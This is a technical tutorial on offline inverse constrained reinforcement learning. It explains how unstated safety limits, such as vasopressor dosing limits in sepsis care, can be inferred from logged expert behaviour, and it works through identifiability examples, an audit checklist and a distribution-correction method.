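# Inferring constraints from logged data: offline inverse constrained reinforcement learning

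## The task and the data it starts from

Inverse constrained reinforcement learning (ICRL) is a branch of machine learning that infers the unstated limits an expert respects from records of the expert's behavior. It builds on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to make a sequence of decisions that earns the most numerical reward. Most ICRL methods must act in an environment, or a simulator of it, while they learn. Offline ICRL has only a fixed log of past decisions. It suits fields such as driving, where people keep to many unwritten limits and few would let a half-trained program experiment. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022) point out in *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that human drivers settle on an implicit speed limit and a minimum gap to other cars, both of which change with traffic, weather and social norms.

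The treatment of sepsis in intensive care is another example. *Offline Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe-Critical Decision Making in Healthcare* (Fang, Liu and Gong, 2024) uses patient records from the research database MIMIC-III, divided into four-hour steps. Each step contains the patient's vital signs and laboratory values, and the doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressor (a drug that raises blood pressure) that the physicians gave. Vasopressor doses typically range from 0.1 to 0.2 micrograms per kilogram per minute, and clinical research associates doses above 0.75 with higher mortality. The physicians exceeded 0.75 in 2.27% of cases, while an unconstrained policy from DDPG, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, did so in 7.44%. The policy also changed the dose by more than 0.75 between two time points in 21% of cases, compared with 2.45% for the physicians.

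The missing limit is hard to write by hand. A flat cap at 0.75, for example, ignores differences in what patients tolerate, and the physicians themselves sometimes exceed it. When Fang and colleagues trained a policy under a hand-written cost function, it avoided dangerous doses only by never giving the drug. The task therefore starts from a log of treatment and a reward that scores the patient's condition. From these, the user wants to infer the limit the physicians followed, or at least obtain a treatment policy that follows it too.

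### Costs, limits and occupancy

The usual formal setting is the constrained Markov decision process. It has states s, actions a, a transition probability p(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′, a reward r(s, a), a cost c(s, a) that is never negative, and a limit ε on total cost. It also has a distribution μ₀(s) of starting states and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later steps count for less. A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. The best policy solves this problem:

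maximise E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ] subject to E[ Σₜ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ ε

That is, it earns the most reward on average among all policies whose average total cost stays within the limit. In the sepsis log, s is the patient's condition, a is the pair of doses, and c would be positive for a dose too high for that patient. "Markov" means that the current state contains everything relevant to what happens next. Real logs can violate this assumption. Fang and colleagues found that physicians gave different doses to patients with the same recorded state because they also looked at the patient's history.

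The limit ε sets how strict the constraint is. If ε = 0, the constraint is hard and the policy may never take an action with positive cost, whereas a soft constraint, with ε above zero, only requires the average cost to stay within the limit. Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Soft Constraints from Constrained Expert Demonstrations*, illustrate the difference with the rule "do not use more than 3 units of energy". Two equally likely trips that use 2 and 4 units satisfy the soft version, because they average 3, but break the hard one. They also argue that hard constraints suit random environments badly, since a policy there can rarely rule out violations entirely. They fix the limit in advance and learn only the cost, because multiplying both by the same positive number leaves the constraint unchanged.

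Most offline methods work with a policy's occupancy measure, the discounted share of time it spends in each state-action pair:

ρ(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

Here P is the probability that an agent following the policy is in state s at step t and takes action a. The factor 1 − γ makes the occupancies of all pairs sum to one over an infinite horizon. If γ is 0.9, a pair that the agent always visits at the first step and never again has an occupancy of 0.1, and a pair it always visits at the second step and at no other has an occupancy of 0.09. Average total reward and cost then become sums weighted by occupancy. The budget condition becomes Σ ρ(s, a) c(s, a) ≤ (1 − γ) ε, and a hard constraint requires ρ(s, a) c(s, a) = 0 for every pair, so any pair with positive cost must have zero occupancy.

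Not every set of shares is achievable, since a policy cannot spend time in a state without first getting there. The Bellman flow condition expresses this for each state s:

Σₐ ρ(s, a) = (1 − γ) μ₀(s) + γ Σ ρ(s′, a′) p(s | s′, a′)

The left side is the share of time spent in s. The right side is the share due to episodes that begin in s, plus the discounted share that flows in from the states before it, summed over all pairs (s′, a′). Any non-negative ρ that satisfies this condition in every state is the occupancy measure of some policy, and dividing ρ(s, a) by the total for state s gives that policy's action probabilities. A method can therefore search over occupancy measures instead of policies. This is convenient offline because the log is a sample from the occupancy measure of whoever produced it, and its transitions are samples of p.

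### The online loop

Online ICRL finds the cost function by trial and error. It starts with little or no cost anywhere, solves the constrained control problem by acting in the environment, and compares the resulting behaviour with the expert's. It then raises the cost wherever the policy goes and the expert does not, and repeats the process until the policy reproduces the expert's behaviour. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this on a grid. The first policy goes straight to the goal while the expert takes a detour, so the method forbids the region on the direct path. The next policy takes a different short cut that the expert did not use either, so the method forbids that too.

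Gaurav and colleagues define the comparison step precisely. Among cost functions that keep the expert within the limit, it selects the one that maximizes the lowest cost of any policy found so far. They prove that this exact version reaches a policy with the same trajectories as the expert if only one policy attains the expert's reward. Their practical algorithm replaces the difficult inner problem with a weighted mixture of past policies. This loses the guarantee, though the algorithm still converged in their experiments. The theorem applies only to the policy, and a cost function that reproduces the expert's behavior can still differ from the true one.

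*Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2021), which later papers usually cite as Malik et al., introduced the neural version of the loop. An earlier method by Scobee and Sastry built a list of forbidden state-action pairs one at a time and needed a discrete world with known transition probabilities. Anwar and colleagues replaced the list with a neural network ζ(s, a), which outputs values near 1 for allowed pairs and near 0 for forbidden ones, and used 1 − ζ as the cost.

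Each round of their algorithm first trains a policy for high reward under the current cost. A multiplier puts more weight on cost whenever the policy exceeds the limit. The algorithm then samples trajectories from this policy and adjusts the network, pushing ζ up on the expert's trajectories and down on the sampled ones. An extra penalty pulls ζ towards 1 so that the network forbids no more than necessary. The group wanted hard constraints, but because the network's output never reaches exactly 1, a limit of zero would have ruled out every policy. They set the limit to a very small positive value instead.

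Only the network update among these operations can run on stored data. Training the policy and sampling from it both require someone to carry out actions and record what follows. Anwar and colleagues did this in a simulator that lacked the hazard. In their example, the expert avoids a bridge because there is a lion on it, but the simulator has no lion, so the learner can cross without harm. Without a simulator, the same step has to happen in the real world. The early rounds are the worst because the cost function is still almost empty, so the policy takes rewarding paths straight through the forbidden region. On a sepsis ward, the first round would mean treating patients by a policy with no dose limit. Better engineering would not remove these violations, because the method needs them to learn where the constraint lies. Its evidence is the rewarding paths that the expert declined. Quan, Xu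 and Liu (2024) therefore call unlimited sampling infeasible where collecting data is dangerous and expensive, and they propose a solver that works from a log in *Learning Constraints from Offline Demonstrations via Superior Distribution Correction Estimation*.

### What the offline learner receives

An offline log consists of records (s, a, r, s′): a state, the action taken, the reward, and the next state. Some trajectories are labeled as expert data. The rest are non-expert data of unknown quality, and some of them may violate the constraint. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, describe the input to the method of Quan and colleagues this way. They object that someone had to run possibly unsafe policies to collect the non-expert data, which only moves the risk earlier. They work on the harder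 case where the log contains only expert data.

A cost function counts as a solution if the best policy under it reproduces the expert's occupancy measure, and many different cost functions usually meet this condition. The log in offline ICRL does not record costs, so a non-expert trajectory may well contain a violation with no label showing the step where it happened. In offline constrained reinforcement learning, the subject of *Semi-gradient DICE for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the designer instead defines the cost beforehand, and the learner only has to find a good policy within the limit.

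| Setting | Expert trajectories | Other trajectories | Cost labels | Acting in the environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online ICRL | yes | produced during training | no | yes |
| Offline constrained reinforcement learning | not required | yes | yes | no |
| Offline ICRL, mixed log | yes, labelled | yes, quality unknown | no | no |
| Offline ICRL, expert data only | yes | no | no | no |

Most ICRL methods assume that the reward is known, because otherwise, as Gaurav and colleagues observe, it is hard to tell whether a behaviour obeys a constraint or pursues a reward. This assumption deserves more scrutiny than it usually gets, because hospital records contain no reward. Fang and colleagues took their reward from earlier studies, which had based it on medical knowledge. If such a reward omits something that physicians care about, the method will attribute the resulting behaviour to a constraint.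 Labelling the data as expert also assumes that the physicians obeyed the constraint and treated patients close to optimally within it.

### Why unlogged actions look too good

Even with a known cost, learning a policy from a fixed log runs into a difficulty of its own. Many reinforcement-learning algorithms estimate a value Q(s, a), the total discounted reward to expect after taking action a in state s and acting well from then on. Q-learning, the textbook case, adjusts Q towards a target that it computes from each logged record:

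y = r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′)

The maximum is taken over every possible action in the next state, including actions that nobody ever took there. The estimates for those actions are extrapolations, some too high and others too low, and the maximum selects one that is too high. For example, if four doses all have a true value of 10 and their estimates are 8, 9, 11 and 13, the target uses 13. That inflated figure then enters the value of the preceding state, and of the one before it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as contamination of the other estimates.

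If the policy could act in the environment, it would take the overvalued action and receive less reward than estimated, and the estimate would fall. The tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) identifies the loss of this correction as one of the largest obstacles to using such methods offline. Techniques that stabilise online training, such as keeping two value estimates, reduce the overvaluation only slightly, according to *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* (2025). The usual remedy, behaviour regularisation, keeps the learned policy close to the behaviour in the log. *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) lists it alongside a common alternative, which is to learn values that are deliberately too low.

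DDPG also trains its policy to seek out high Q-values, so some of its extreme doses in the sepsis study may come from overvaluation and not from a limit missing in the reward. Comparing its doses with the physicians' cannot separate the two causes. Constraint inference in general faces the same problem. A method that uses constraints to explain why physicians passed up seemingly valuable doses may forbid a dose merely because the log lacks data on it and its value was overestimated. Keeping the policy close to logged behaviour guards against this, but the policy may then never reach the forbidden behaviour that would reveal the constraint.

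### A constraint or a policy

Some researchers want to recover the constraint itself so they can reuse it when the task changes. Anwar and colleagues showed that their learned constraints could transfer to agents with a different body or a different reward. Others want only a safe policy for a single task. *SafeDICE* learns such a policy offline from unlabelled demonstrations and a set of demonstrations known to be bad, by imitating the behaviour that remains once the bad part is removed. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to Maintain Safety Through Expert Demonstrations*, also aim to learn a policy, using Q-values that combine expected reward with an assessment of how safe a state is.

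A small example from the survey by Liu and colleagues shows why the choice between a constraint and a penalty matters. The shortest path to a goal earns a reward of 10 and passes through a certain state. The next shortest earns 9 and avoids that state, and the expert always takes it. The state could be forbidden, or it could carry a penalty of, say, 1.5, which would lower the shortest path's reward to 8.5. Both explanations fit the expert's behavior equally well. But if the reward changes so that the longer path earns only 8, an agent with the constraint still takes that path, while an agent with the penalty takes the shortest one because 8.5 is more than 8.

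The penalty was good enough for the original task, and it is easier to learn because using a single reward avoids constrained optimisation and makes training more stable. It is a reasonable choice for someone who wants only a policy, provided the log covers what that policy will actually do. A reusable constraint, however, needs correct costs even for state-action pairs that no good policy for the current task would visit, because a policy for the next task may visit them.

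## What the logs can and cannot determine about a constraint

### The inference and its premises

A log contains evidence about an unstated limit when the expert passed up reward that it could have had. Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, gave an early version of this argument for robots and vehicles. It has four premises:

1. The expert obeys the constraint.
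2. No other behaviour that obeys the constraint earns more reward than the expert's.
3. The reward function in use is the one that the expert maximises.
4. Some other behaviour is possible in the environment and earns more than the expert's.

The other behaviour must therefore break the constraint somewhere. Otherwise it would be permitted and would earn more reward than the expert's, which the optimality premise rules out. The argument is valid, so its conclusion can be wrong only where a premise is false.

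ICRL methods treat whatever the expert does as allowed, so an expert who violates a constraint removes the evidence for it. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019) requires every demonstration to respect a constraint perfectly, and warns that its method may otherwise learn a weaker one. The sepsis records would not meet this requirement for a flat cap on the dose, because the physicians occasionally exceeded it.

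A reward that omits something the expert cares about, as the sepsis reward might, makes a preference look like a prohibition. One way to get a more trustworthy reward is to learn it from data that predate the constraint. Scobee and Sastry tried this with 16 volunteers. They learned a reward from paths across an empty floor, then added an obstacle and inferred constraints from the new paths. The method found the obstacle but missed some of its cells and wrongly forbade three others. A hospital that introduced a dosing rule on a known date could likewise learn a reward from its earlier records and infer constraints from the later ones.

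The higher-reward behaviour also has to be physically possible. Chou and colleagues consider only trajectories that satisfy the known dynamics and control limits and connect the same start and goal. If the model allows behaviour that the real system can't produce, the learner will report physical limits as constraints. Scobee and Sastry accept this, and describe a generic car model that allows speeds up to 500 km/h and accelerations up to 12 m/s². With that model, a method might infer both a legal limit of 100 km/h and an engine limit of 4 m/s². The difference between the two kinds of limit hardly matters for driving that car, but it does matter for transferring the legal limit to a more powerful one.

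In a random environment, we must compare average rewards. A patient may recover unusually well on an ordinary dose, and that trajectory will earn more than the physicians' average without violating any constraint. The method of Quan and colleagues, described in the next section, therefore estimates a whole occupancy measure that earns more than the expert's.

The conclusion is also weaker for a soft constraint, because the higher-reward behaviour then exceeds the total budget, but each of its actions may be acceptable in moderation. Yue, Li and Liu (2024), in *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, prove that if some action the expert never takes would yield more reward, the expert's expected cost must equal the budget. Otherwise, the expert could have taken that action occasionally and gained more reward while staying within the budget.

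### Four routes to a goal

We can count the constraints that are consistent with a log in a small example. An agent chooses one of four separate routes to a goal, and each route passes through two cells.

| Route | Cells | Return | Share of the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | a1, a2 | 10 | 2% |
| B | b1, b2 | 8 | 58% |
| C | c1, c2 | 6 | 40% |
| D | d1, d2 | 9 | 0% |

The constraint is hard, and the forbidden cells are a2 and d1. This blocks A and D, so the expert takes B. The log mixes expert trajectories, all on B, with non-expert ones. Someone who has only the log does not know which cells are forbidden. Each of the eight cells could be forbidden or allowed, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible sets of forbidden cells.

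In the next table, we multiply together the number of possibilities for each route. A route with no evidence has four: neither cell is forbidden, only the first is, only the second is, or both are.

| Evidence | A | B | C | D | Sets that fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 256 |
| The expert takes B | 4 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 64 |
| The log also shows that A returns 10 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 48 |
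| D's return of 9 is known too | 3 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 36 |

The expert crosses b1 and b2, so both must be allowed. Route A has a higher return than B, so at least one of A's cells must be forbidden, which leaves three of the four combinations of allowed and forbidden cells on that route. The same would hold for D if its return were known. Chou and colleagues write these conditions as an integer program in which a forbidden cell has the value 1 and an allowed cell has the value 0. The values along an expert's path must sum to 0, and those along a path with a higher return must sum to at least 1.

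Route C makes up 40% of the log but rules out nothing. It returns only 6, so the expert would avoid it whether or not it was forbidden, and more trips along C would not change that. Scobee and Sastry found the same problem in a grid world where the agent travels from the bottom left corner to the bottom right. Their method never found one of the true constraints, a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, because an agent heading for that goal would hardly ever make such a move anyway. The gap is harmless until the reward changes. If C returns 12 in a new task, the agent will favor it, and the old log contains no evidence that C is safe.

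We can infer from the trips along route A that a violation occurred, but not where, because every logged trip along A crosses both a1 and a2. The forbidden cell could be a1, a2 or both. Any of these answers blocks the route for the current task, but a later task that passes through only one of the cells would need the correct answer.

Route D would be as useful as A if the log contained it, but no log from the same source ever will. Route A is rare. If each trajectory independently has a 2% chance of following it, a log of n trajectories contains A with probability 1 − 0.98ⁿ, which is 64% for 50 trajectories, 95% for 149 and 98% for 200. If a log contains neither route, an analyst cannot tell from it which one is rare and which one the source never takes, because a route absent from n trajectories may still have a true frequency of up to about 3/n (at 95% confidence), or 1.5% for 200 trajectories.

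The log therefore gives the least information about the actions that people avoided most carefully. If a ward's physicians avoided all dangerous doses, its log contains no examples of them. A learned dynamics model can simulate such violations, as a later section describes, but its predictions for D would still be extrapolations.

### When the expert falls short of optimal

All these counts assume that B is the best permitted route. If the expert may fall up to 2.5 short of optimal, A could be permitted and the expert could have lost 2 by not taking it. A is then no longer evidence of a violation, and the count goes back from 48 to 64. If the expert can fall at most 1.5 short, A is still evidence, but D would not be, even if its return were recorded. Behaviour with a higher return than the expert's proves a violation only when the difference is larger than the expert's possible shortfall.

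Chou and colleagues express this allowance as a ratio. They score trajectories by a cost to minimise, such as travel time, and assume that a demonstration's cost is at most 1 + δ times that of the best permitted trajectory. If a demonstration has a cost of 10 and δ is 0.25, the best permitted trajectory has a cost of at least 8, so only trajectories with a cost below 8 are certain to be unsafe. Choosing δ is awkward because the method infers constraints from the expert's mistakes if δ is too small and discards the evidence if it is too large.

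Scobee and Sastry use a probabilistic model in which the expert follows a trajectory with probability proportional to the exponential of its return. If route A is permitted and has a return 2 higher than route B, the expert is about 7.4 times as likely to take A. One trip along B is therefore weak evidence that A is forbidden, but fifty trips along B and none along A would be overwhelming evidence. This works if the expert's errors are independent from one trip to the next, but real experts also have habits. A physician trained never to prescribe a certain drug will avoid it every time, whether it is dangerous or merely unfamiliar, so a thousand such records are no better than one for telling which is the case.

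### The feasible constraint set

With the returns of all four routes known and an optimal expert, 36 sets of forbidden cells remain. Together they form the feasible constraint set, which contains every constraint under which the expert's behaviour would be optimal. Yue and colleagues describe this set for general problems by checking each state-action pair in turn. Let Qᶜ(s, a) be the expected total cost of taking action a in state s and then following the expert, and let Vᶜ(s) be the expected total cost of following the expert from s onwards. Qʳ and Vʳ are the same quantities for reward. Their conditions are:

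- If the expert takes a in s, then Qᶜ(s, a) = Vᶜ(s).
- If the expert never takes a in s although Qʳ(s, a) > Vʳ(s), then Qᶜ(s, a) > Vᶜ(s).
- If the expert never takes a in s and Qʳ(s, a) ≤ Vʳ(s), then Qᶜ(s, a) ≤ Vᶜ(s).

The conditions hold for hard constraints, and for soft ones if the expert always takes the same action in the same state. The condition on actions that yield no more reward than the expert's comes from a decision to forbid only what is necessary, which Yue and colleagues make part of their definition. It does not follow from the expert's behaviour. Under that decision, route C stays allowed and routes A and D must each have exactly one forbidden cell, which reduces the 36 sets to 4.

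When an unused route earns exactly the same reward as the expert's, Yue and colleagues count it as a violation in their informal explanation but not in their formal conditions. The formal version is safer, since an expert with two equally good routes may simply have picked one.

For a hard constraint, the costs that satisfy the conditions have a simple form:

c(s, a) = ζ(s, a) [ Qʳ(s, a) − Vʳ(s) ]

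Here ζ is a scale factor, positive for pairs that yield more reward than the expert's choice and zero for the others. The bracket is the reward advantage, the extra reward from taking a once before returning to the expert's policy. Any error in the estimated advantage becomes an error in the cost, multiplied by ζ. The advantage depends on where a leads, so estimating it requires transitions that the expert's data lack. Yue and colleagues reduce the error by having an agent collect these transitions. An offline learner can get them only from the non-expert trajectories it already has.

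### Choosing between a minimal and a pessimistic constraint

Training a policy requires a single constraint, so someone has to choose one from the feasible set. One option is the minimal constraint, which forbids only what must be forbidden to explain the expert's behavior. Another is the pessimistic constraint, which forbids everything the expert was not seen doing.

Scobee and Sastry's method aims for the minimal constraint set. Suppose its model of the environment contains all four routes. Before the method adds any constraint, its probability formula gives A 66%, D 24%, B 9% and C 1%. All the demonstrations follow B. Forbidding a cell on A raises B's probability to 26%, forbidding one on D as well raises it to 88%, and forbidding one on C raises it to 100%. Each added constraint makes the demonstrations more likely, so a method that only maximises likelihood will forbid everything the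 expert did not do.

To prevent this, they pick at each step the small constraint that removes the most remaining probability, and stop when the fit improves by less than a threshold. They measure fit by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the demonstrated and predicted trajectories, which in this example is the negative logarithm of B's probability. The three steps reduce this divergence by 1.07, 1.22 and 0.13. With the threshold of 0.1 from their experiments, the method would needlessly forbid a cell on C, whereas with 0.2 it would stop after A and D. It also has no basis for choosing between a1 and a2, because forbidding either removes the same trajectories.

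Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, take the pessimistic approach. They represent each expert by its average discounted feature totals, which can be occupancy measures in a finite problem. They permit only policies whose totals are a weighted average of the experts', and so lie in the experts' convex hull. If two policies each stay within a cost budget, any mixture of them does too, so every policy in the hull is safe. The proof requires only that the experts be safe, even if they are suboptimal and the reward is unknown. They also prove that no larger set can guarantee safety without further assumptions, because any policy outside the hull breaks some constraint under which all the experts are optimal.

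That result allows for soft constraints. Suppose the experts cross a risky junction on 10% of their trips. A policy that crosses it every time visits no new state-action pair, yet it could exceed a budget that the experts respected. If the analyst knows that the constraint is hard, a single expert visit proves that a state-action pair is safe, and the hull is more restrictive than necessary.

Neither the minimal nor the pessimistic constraint recovers the true constraint from the original log, which lacks D. A minimal constraint forbids only a1 or only a2. It leaves D open, so an agent that later discovers D's return of 9 will take D and cross d1. The pessimistic constraint forbids all six cells outside B. It is safe, but four of those cells are harmless, and the agent can only repeat the expert's route.

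Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023) make that objection to the convex hull in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, arguing that a learner limited to replaying experts cannot generalise and may do very badly on a new task. Lindner and colleagues prove that the loss in performance disappears as the number of demonstrations grows, provided that the experts are optimal or nearly so and that their rewards come from the same distribution as those of future tasks. The number required can be very large, though, because it depends on how many corners the true set of safe policies has. Four constraints on ten features could produce about 1,000 corners. For a 95% chance of no loss, their bound for exactly optimal experts is then roughly 200,000 demonstrated policies. This is a worst-case figure, but it suggests that the hull suits problems with few features and many varied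 experts.

### Demonstrations on several tasks

Under a hard constraint, only an expert's visit can prove that a cell is allowed. Violating trajectories with higher reward than the expert's help identify forbidden cells, but lower-reward trajectories don't show whether a cell is safe. Experts with different goals are useful because they visit different cells.

Suppose a second task gives C a return of 12 and leaves the other returns unchanged, and its expert takes C. Both c1 and c2 must then be allowed, so only 12 of the 48 sets that fit the original log remain. In a third task, the goal lies next to a1, and the expert enters a1 and leaves without crossing a2. This shows that a1 is allowed, so the forbidden cell on A must be a2. The four remaining sets differ only in which cells on D they forbid.

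Kim and colleagues' method takes a reward and a set of expert trajectories for each task, and assumes that the dynamics and the constraint are the same across tasks. It looks for a single cost function that keeps every expert within the limit while penalising the learner's policies on all tasks. With only one task, a learner that explores at random will occasionally visit every reachable state, so the objective favours forbidding every state that the expert did not visit. With several tasks, there is less reason to forbid the states that other experts visited.

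Lindner and colleagues prove that, for some constraints, no single fixed penalty added to every task's reward makes the experts of two tasks both optimal. Kim and colleagues avoid this problem by letting the weight on the cost differ between tasks.

Kim and colleagues give a geometric condition, which they call strong, under which experts on different tasks determine the constraint completely. They treat each expert's occupancy measure as a point in a space with one dimension per state-action pair, and the constraint as a flat boundary through that space. Determining the boundary requires as many independent experts as there are pairs, and the constraint must have reduced each expert's reward. Every expert must also visit every reachable pair at least occasionally. Under a hard constraint with non-negative costs, such an expert would have to enter forbidden pairs, so the result does not cover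 the four routes or most safety rules of that kind.

Kim and colleagues conclude that recovering the constraint exactly is the wrong goal for realistic problems. They guarantee that the learned policy earns at least as much reward as the expert and violates the true constraint by at most a small extra amount that shrinks with training. The guarantee applies to a policy for the demonstrated tasks, not to a reusable constraint.

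Imperfect experts can also narrow the possibilities if there is a known limit on how imperfect they are. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) proves this for unknown rewards. Each demonstrator has an upper bound on its shortfall, and the method keeps the rewards consistent with every bound. Adding a demonstrator never enlarges this set. The set is certain to shrink if the new demonstrator's bound is less than the share of time it spends in new state-action pairs, divided by the number of pairs already in the data. For example, a demonstrator that spends 10% of its time in new pairs, added to data with 50 pairs, would need a bound below 0.002. This is less strict than it looks, because the method scales the rewards of all pairs to sum to one, which makes the average reward tiny too. With enough coverage, the method can recover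 the right set of rewards even if no demonstrator is close to optimal. The theorems do not extend directly to constraints, but the four routes show the same effect, since an expert known to fall at most 1.5 short still proves that A contains a violation.

### What an offline log can establish

More data of the same kind will not fill gaps in coverage. Liu and colleagues class only 6 of the 18 ICRL methods in their survey's main table as designed for demonstrations that cover only part of the environment. The clearest results on what can still be learned come from offline inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward instead of a constraint. In *Offline Inverse RL*, Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024) prove that even an infinitely long log with partial coverage is not enough to learn the feasible reward set, which contains all rewards under which the expert is optimal. Testing a reward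 means comparing the expert's actions with the alternatives. This requires knowing where the alternatives lead, but the log is compatible with every possible outcome of an action nobody took.

An inner and an outer bound on the feasible set, the rewards that make the expert optimal under the true transition model, can be determined from a log. The inner bound contains the rewards that make the expert optimal under every transition model compatible with the log, and the outer bound contains those that do so under at least one. No tighter bounds are learnable. A candidate reward is feasible if it lies inside the inner bound and infeasible if it lies outside the outer bound. If it lies between the two, its feasibility can't be determined from that log.

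The argument carries over to constraints because the missing transitions are the same. An ICRL user knows the reward r(s, a) of each step, but the return of an unlogged route still depends on where its actions lead. Applied to the four routes, the two bounds are:

| Routes in the log | Sets that fit whatever the other routes return | Sets that fit for at least one possible return |
|---|---|---|
| B | 27 | 64 |
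| B and C | 36 | 64 |
| A, B and C | 36 | 48 |
| All four | 36 | 36 |

If the log contains only B, any of the other routes might return more than 8. A set that fits in every case must therefore block all three. There are three ways to block each route, so 27 sets qualify. Adding C to the log shows that C returns only 6, so a constraint can leave C open and still explain the expert's behavior. This justifies leaving C out of a minimal constraint, but it doesn't prove that C is safe. Adding A lowers the outer count from 64 to 48. The 12 sets still in dispute block A but leave D open, and only information about D can settle whether they fit.

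Lazzati and colleagues found the same weakness in logs that contain only expert data. Any reward that is certain to be feasible from such a log gives the expert's action at least as much immediate reward as every other action in the same state. A learner using that reward does little more than copy the expert, just as the 27 sets block every route the expert did not take. Knowing where another action leads removes the restriction for that action, if it leads somewhere different from the expert's.

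Real logs are finite, so even the transitions they contain are uncertain. The group's PIRLO algorithm accounts for this by considering every transition model close to the estimated one, which makes the inner bound smaller and the outer bound larger. The true set then lies between them with high probability. This adds a term that grows with the sixth power of the horizon to the bound on the number of trajectories required. That bound also contains ln(1/δ) / ln(1/(1 − ρ)), where ρ is the frequency of the rarest pair in the logged behaviour and δ is the acceptable chance of failure. With ρ = 0.02 and δ = 0.05, this equals 148.3, which rounds up to the 149 trajectories calculated for route A.

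These guarantees apply to finite state and action spaces and to an expert who always takes the same action in the same state. The sample sizes are for inferring rewards, and a version for constraints would need its own proof. Unlike a reward, a hard constraint that explains the expert's behavior still explains it after we forbid more cells that the expert never enters. No amount of non-expert data can therefore rule out the pessimistic constraint.

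### Auditing a log before training

An analyst can make most of these checks with a spreadsheet and a rough model of the environment.

1. Write down where the reward came from, then rescore the log under one or two plausible alternatives. If a trajectory beats the expert under one version and not under another, do not count it as evidence of a violation.
2. Search the expert trajectories for breaches of limits that are already known. If there are any, either relabel those trajectories or use a soft constraint, since a hard one cannot explain them.
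3. Compare experts who started from similar states. If one averages 9 and another 7 under the same rules, the weaker one falls at least 2 short of optimal. The true shortfall may be larger, because the best expert may not be optimal either.
4. Count the non-expert behaviours whose average return beats the expert's by more than that shortfall. If there are none, the log cannot show that anything is forbidden, and any constraint learned from it will reflect the method's defaults.
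5. For each behaviour that remains, list the state-action pairs that no expert visits. One such pair identifies a hard constraint's forbidden pair, whereas a long list means that the blame is still ambiguous. Expert data from other tasks may clear some of the suspects, but first confirm that the same constraint and dynamics applied there.
6. List the state-action pairs that a good policy for the next task would need, and mark those that are missing from the log. For each missing pair, 3 divided by the number of independent trajectories gives a rough upper limit on how often trajectories from that source contain it.
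7. Take a few constraints that domain experts consider plausible and sort them into those that fit whatever the unlogged actions lead to, those that cannot fit, and those that the log leaves undecided. If the undecided ones disagree about actions that the next policy is likely to take, collect more data or ask the experts about those actions before training.

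## Inferring the constraint by distribution correction

Even when a log passes these checks, the analyst still has to find the violations in it. Quan and colleagues automated this search with Inverse Constrained Superior Distribution Correction Estimation (ICSDICE). Zhang and colleagues call it the primary earlier offline method and use it as their main baseline. They also note that its central idea resembles Chou and colleagues' argument about behaviour that earns more reward than the expert's. ICSDICE has no model of the environment to generate such behaviour, so it reweights the logged records until they describe a policy that earns more reward than the expert.

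Reweighting can uncover violations that no single logged trajectory reveals. Suppose two logged trips pass through the same junction. One earns 6 before the junction and 2 after it, and the other earns 3 before and 5 after, so both return 8. A policy that combines the better halves returns 11. If the expert returns 9, only the combination beats the expert, so the combination must contain a violation. This only works if the recorded state at the junction includes everything that affects what follows. The recorded state may be incomplete in the sepsis log, where physicians also relied on the patient's history. Two patients with the same recorded state could differ enough that the second half of one treatment would have failed on the other.

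### From the objective to density ratios

The starting point is the constrained problem over occupancy measures. Liu and colleagues write out the offline version in their survey. With d(s, a) for the log's occupancy measure, it is:

maximise Σ ρ(s, a) r(s, a) − β D(ρ ‖ d)

subject to ρ(s, a) c(s, a) ≤ 0 for every pair, and to the Bellman flow condition for every state

The cost condition is the hard constraint. The term D is an f-divergence, one of a family of measures of how far one distribution lies from another, and β sets its weight. It is defined as D(ρ ‖ d) = Σ d(s, a) f(w(s, a)), where w(s, a) = ρ(s, a) / d(s, a) is the density ratio and f is a convex function that equals zero at 1. This penalty, a form of behaviour regularisation, is zero when the policy matches the log and grows as the policy moves away from it. With the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which corresponds to f(w)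 = w ln w − w + 1, the penalty becomes infinite if the policy visits any pair the log doesn't contain.

The Bellman flow condition is awkward because it involves the transition probabilities p, which nobody knows. The usual solution is to pass to the dual problem. We give each state a multiplier v(s), which acts as a price on any imbalance between the occupancy that flows into the state and the occupancy that the policy spends there. We then add the priced imbalances to the objective and collect the terms that belong to each state-action pair:

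(1 − γ) Σ μ₀(s) v(s) + Σ d(s, a) [ w(s, a) e(s, a) − β f(w(s, a)) ]

where e(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) v(s′) − v(s)

The multiplier v(s) acts as the value of state s, so e(s, a) is a kind of advantage. It equals the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, minus the value of the current state.

For fixed multipliers, each bracket depends only on its own density ratio, so we can maximise the brackets one pair at a time. For the KL divergence the answer is

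w(s, a) = exp( e(s, a) / β )

An action with an advantage of zero keeps its logged frequency. Better actions gain weight exponentially and worse ones lose it. Putting this back into the expression leaves a problem in the multipliers alone:

minimise (1 − γ) Σ μ₀(s) v(s) + β Σ d(s, a) [ exp( e(s, a) / β ) − 1 ]

Pairs that already have a positive cost must have a ratio of zero, so they add only a constant, and the method can leave their records out of the sum.

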